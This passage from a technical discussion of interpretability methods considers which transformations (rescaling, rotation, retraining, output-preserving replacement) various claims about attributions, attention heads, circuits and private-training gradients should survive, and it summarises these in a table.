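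Gradients with respect to the input meet this requirement, but DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not. Both methods pass scores back through the network layer by layer, using ratios of finite differences in place of gradients, and these ratios generally don't combine across layers as gradients do.

The strict requirement is right for claims about the function, such as the earlier one about income and loan scores, but it is too strict for claims about mechanism. It would stop a method from distinguishing the OR network from the simpler one that just outputs $A$, and that difference matters to anyone planning to prune or edit them.

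The raw gradient ranking doesn't describe the mechanism either. Rescaling a head's query and key weights changes the ranking but leaves the head's attention pattern, its output and the model's output unchanged. The ranking does describe how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the stored weights. That is the right quantity for predicting the next step of private training, because the training procedure uses those weights and clips those gradients.

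There is a similar dispute over circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* acknowledges an objection to its own design, based on evidence that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation. If a search picks one of many equivalent circuits, a change in the result may only show which one it picked. This objection applies to claims about the computation, such as that the model finds the repeated name and suppresses it, but not to claims that particular edges cause a behaviour. Joshi and colleagues similarly treat identifiability as picking out a class of internal structures that fit the evidence, rather than a single true list of concepts.

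Some researchers want to study mechanisms only at a level that different networks share. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looks for small subspaces that recur across training runs and are necessary and sufficient for a task, and recommends studying these instead of details that vary with the seed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to test whether two models carry out the same algorithm without first describing the algorithm. The idea is that if two algorithms are equivalent, the internal representations of two networks should be as similar when the networks use different algorithms from the pair as when they use the same one. The test still requires choosing a measure of similarity, and therefore which changes of coordinates to ignore.

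This approach suits a scientist who wants to know how transformers in general solve a task. It is less useful to an auditor judging one particular model, because a fault that appeared in only one training run may be what the auditor needs to find.

The claim therefore determines which transformations belong in the test:

| Claim | Should survive | May change with |
|---|---|---|
| Raising income raises the loan score | Any replacement of the network that keeps its outputs the same | A change in the outputs |
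| This head copies the name to the last position | Rescaling or rotating the weights without changing what the head does, and renumbering the heads if the report follows | Replacement by a different network with the same outputs |
| Models of this kind copy names in this way | The same changes, and retraining from a new seed | A different architecture or different training data |
| Private training will clip this example's gradient | Renumbering or rotating the weights | Rescaling the weights |

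Researchers who can't decide which row their claim belongs to can run the tests for several rows and narrow the claim to match the tests it passes. If a finding about a head holds after rescaling but not in a retrained model, it still applies to the model they studied.
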